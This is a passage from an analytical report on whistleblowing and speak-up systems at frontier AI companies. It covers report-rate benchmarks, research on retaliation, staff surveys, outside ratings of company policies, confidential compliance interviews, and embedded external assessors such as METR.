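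| Reporters a year later | Share who left, were demoted or lost pay, compared with similar colleagues | None | It leaves out people who reported anonymously |

The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. That can be too slow if a release is close, so a frontier developer should also count how many safety concerns it answered before the relevant release.

The last measure is the most revealing and the hardest to collect. Suppose a company receives 83 reports in a year, 37 of them signed. If a tenth of all staff leave each year, three or four of those 37 people should leave within a year for ordinary reasons. Seven or more would leave by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so seven departures would not by themselves show punishment. A board should combine several years of figures before drawing a conclusion, and look at pay and performance reviews as well as departures.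 It should also read the individual files, because one clear case of punishment matters even if the totals look normal.

### What a company of 5,000 should expect

At the NAVEX median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 83 reports a year. If it received 12, chance couldn't explain the difference, because a count of 83 would normally vary by only about nine in either direction.

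The company may have undercounted its reports. Many employees take concerns to a manager, who deals with them and records nothing. NAVEX found that organisations that track reports from every source count many more than those that track only some. The company may also be comparing itself with the wrong group. NAVEX (2025) put the 2024 rate for organisations based in Europe at 0.67 reports per 100 employees, which would mean about 34 reports for a company this size. Listed companies also receive fewer reports than private companies or public bodies.

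The benchmark is probably a little high. Morrison (2026) notes in *Benchmarking* that NAVEX included only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year. A company of 5,000 that received nine would be left out.

If none of this explains the gap, either little goes wrong at the company or its staff keep quiet. The case records can't show which, but the company could find out by asking staff in a survey whether they saw something in the past year that they thought someone should report, and whether they reported it. If the company has 12 reports on file and 300 people saw something, the channel is failing, but if almost nobody did, 12 may be the right number.

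A count of 83 doesn't prove that the channel works for safety concerns, either. Workplace conduct is always the largest category in NAVEX's data, so a company could reach the median through complaints about rude managers and receive no reports about a dangerous model. Its board should ask for a separate count of AI safety concerns, although no published benchmark exists for them. At the median rate, a safety team of 60 would make only about one report of any kind a year, and by chance it would make none in more than a third of years, so interviews are more useful than a count for a team that small.

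### Research on other industries

In Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. The paper used NAVEX data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. It is the best evidence against the worry directors may have that a high number of reports is a sign of a badly run company. In a 2018 summary of an earlier version, Stubben and Welch said that use of the system one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less in settlements over three years.

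The result makes it hard to argue that a hotline with few reports is a good sign, but the study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Managers who encourage staff to speak up may also be more careful about everything else, and a company that simply increased its number of reports might gain nothing.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 per cent, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. The sample contains only frauds that became public, so it leaves out any that an employee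 reported internally and the company fixed without making it public.

Estimates of how often employees who report misconduct suffer retaliation vary widely, mostly because researchers asked different groups of people. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the employees named in their cases were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. Those employees had exposed major frauds under their own names, which is one of the most dangerous ways to report. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' job disputes, surveyed about 42,000 federal staff in 2010. Among those who had been identified as the source of a report, about a third said they had experienced reprisals or threats of them. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey of American workers, 79 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said in 2020 that they had suffered retaliation,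 up from 44 per cent in 2017. Differences in who answered or how the question was worded may explain part of that rise.

Companies' own investigators reach much lower figures. According to NAVEX, they upheld 16 per cent of retaliation complaints in 2025, compared with 44 per cent of reports overall. Some employees mistake a fair review for punishment, but retaliation is also unusually hard to prove, and the investigator works for the company the employee is accusing. The true rate for ordinary internal reports is probably well below 79 per cent, but nobody has measured it well enough for an AI researcher to estimate her own risk.

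Some of this research may not carry over to AI companies. Fraud and harassment have legal definitions, and ignoring reports of them tends to lead to lawsuits that researchers can count. A company that ignores a warning about a dangerous model may suffer no visible consequence for years, so a study like Stubben and Welch's could not detect the effect. AI researchers also argue about risk constantly as part of their work, so a safety team that settles most disputes in meetings might be healthy even if it files few formal reports. A researcher who loses her job can often find another quickly, but she may forfeit far more in unvested shares than the average employee in these studies ever earned.

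### What AI company staff have told AIWI

AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, has surveyed staff anonymously and interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. *AI Companies*, the page for AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, reports that a large share of interviewees did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One survey respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically learn who had attended training on how to report.

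That last claim describes a fault that any company could check for and fix in a day. The rest is harder to use because AIWI gives no sample size on the page, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. The answers show that some staff distrust these systems, but not what share of them do.

AIWI launched the campaign in July 2025 to ask companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Level 1) and evidence of how well their systems work (Level 2), such as the number of reports, the outcomes, retaliation complaints and how satisfied reporters were. At the launch, five of the six companies on its list had not published a policy, according to *Call on AI Companies*. Anthropic has since published a narrow one. None of the six has reached Level 2.

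AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. An AI company could reasonably withhold details that would identify someone, especially if it received only two safety reports in a year. It could still publish a three-year total or report how many of its staff trust its reporting channel.

Until companies publish such figures, a job applicant has to ask for them. She could ask how many safety concerns the company received last year and how many of the people who raised them still work there. She should also ask to see the agreement that people sign when they leave. A recruiter may not know the numbers, but someone at the company should, and a refusal to look them up may be a sign that the system doesn't work well.

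### Ratings by outside groups

The Future of Life Institute's newest index, published in July 2026, scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0.

The leading companies did well on what they promise but badly on whether anyone checks that their systems work. All nine scored zero for measuring the system's effectiveness, for monitoring for retaliation during the 12 months after an investigation, and for having an outsider certify the system. A zero can also mean that the institute found no information, so a company that monitors for retaliation but doesn't disclose it gets the same score as one that doesn't monitor at all.

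The index reviews each company's record separately, and this review shows a clear gap between written policy and conduct. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

An empty public record is a poor guide to whether a company's system works. The institute found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and its reviewers disagreed about whether to give the companies any credit for that. The public record also includes unproven allegations and cases that failed, such as a Google employee's whistleblowing claim that a London tribunal dismissed. The index predates OpenAI's dismissals of autumn 2026.

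Stelling, Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they scored only the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, on 65 criteria. One criterion was speak-up culture, meaning whether the framework commits the company to letting staff raise concerns safely. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI 75 per cent, and OpenAI 25 per cent. Most of the others scored 10 per cent or less.

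xAI's results show how little such a score can mean by itself. It earned 75 per cent from Stelling and colleagues because its framework promises whistleblower protection, and 1.0 out of 10 from the Future of Life Institute, which looked for the details behind the promise and found few. It is also the company that Devin Kim is suing for allegedly firing him over safety complaints. OpenAI has the opposite problem. It lost marks because its framework doesn't promise to refrain from retaliation, although its separate policy on raising concerns does. Stelling and colleagues themselves warn that they assessed written commitments and not practice.

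The raters also have close links to one another. AIWI helped the Future of Life Institute research the companies' policies, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators elsewhere in its index, and both the institute and SaferAI signed AIWI's call for companies to publish their policies. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent raters would be, though these links don't make any of them wrong. A regulator should use the ratings to find promises a company hasn't made, and look elsewhere for evidence that it keeps the ones it has.

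### Confidential interviews

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own rules. According to Stelling and colleagues, G42 has committed to one every year and Anthropic to one roughly every year, though Anthropic's covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Even in a review that narrow, a reviewer who talked to staff in confidence could learn a good deal about the reporting system.

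The reviewer should choose the interviewees from a full staff list, because a company will tend to pick contented employees. She should add people who have reported concerns and people who have left. The company should release all of them in writing from any confidentiality duty that would stop them from answering. The reviewer should hold the interviews away from the company's offices and computers. She should ask everyone the same questions: whether they have held back a concern, what happened when they raised one, and whether anyone asked them to change a result. The published report should leave out any detail that only one or two people could have supplied.

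A small number of interviews can uncover a widespread problem. If managers have pressed a tenth of a 200-person safety team to drop findings, interviewing 20 members at random gives a nearly 90 per cent chance of including at least one person who was pressed. If managers have pressed only one person, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Random interviews can therefore reveal a bad culture, but they will probably miss a single buried test, so the company still needs a working channel for reporting one.

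Interviewees may also lie or withhold information, because their shares lose value if the review goes badly and a promise of anonymity gives little protection in a team of eight. The company also normally pays the reviewer and can hire a more lenient one next year. She has no regulator backing her, unlike the overseers at the Millstone nuclear plant.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor can see more than a visiting reviewer because she is there when decisions happen. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal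 AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

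Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival would want facts about how to do AI research faster. But readers have to trust METR's reasoning from the evidence to its conclusions. The right to disclose redactions makes this tolerable, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. An assessor looking at how a company treats its critics should need far fewer redactions, because facts such as the number of safety reports the company upheld last year would not help anyone train a model.

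Until recently, OpenAI gave outside evaluators less freedom. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from the company's communications and legal team before publishing its post. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can do as much harm as a redaction if the model launches in the meantime, so each report should state whether OpenAI asked for one and how long it lasted.

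These terms improve on the written frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, in which none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

OpenAI's staff are not free to speak to all of the assessors. Apollo must involve the company when an unapproved employee approaches it. This may be a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means employees cannot raise concerns with Apollo confidentially. METR's staff work in the same offices as Anthropic's employees, which makes them easy to find but does not make it any safer to tell them about a concern without the company's written permission.

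A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors could not work under those conditions. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but friendships are harder to rule out in a field this small.

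Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR's staff know this. Gyges still goes too far in dismissing the arrangement altogether, because METR told the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. An evaluator under the company's control would have been tempted to leave that out.

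An assessor studying a company's models has no particular reason to look at its hotline. A board that wants the hotline checked should include it in the assessor's scope, along with access to closed safety cases and permission to contact the people who raised them, including those who have left.
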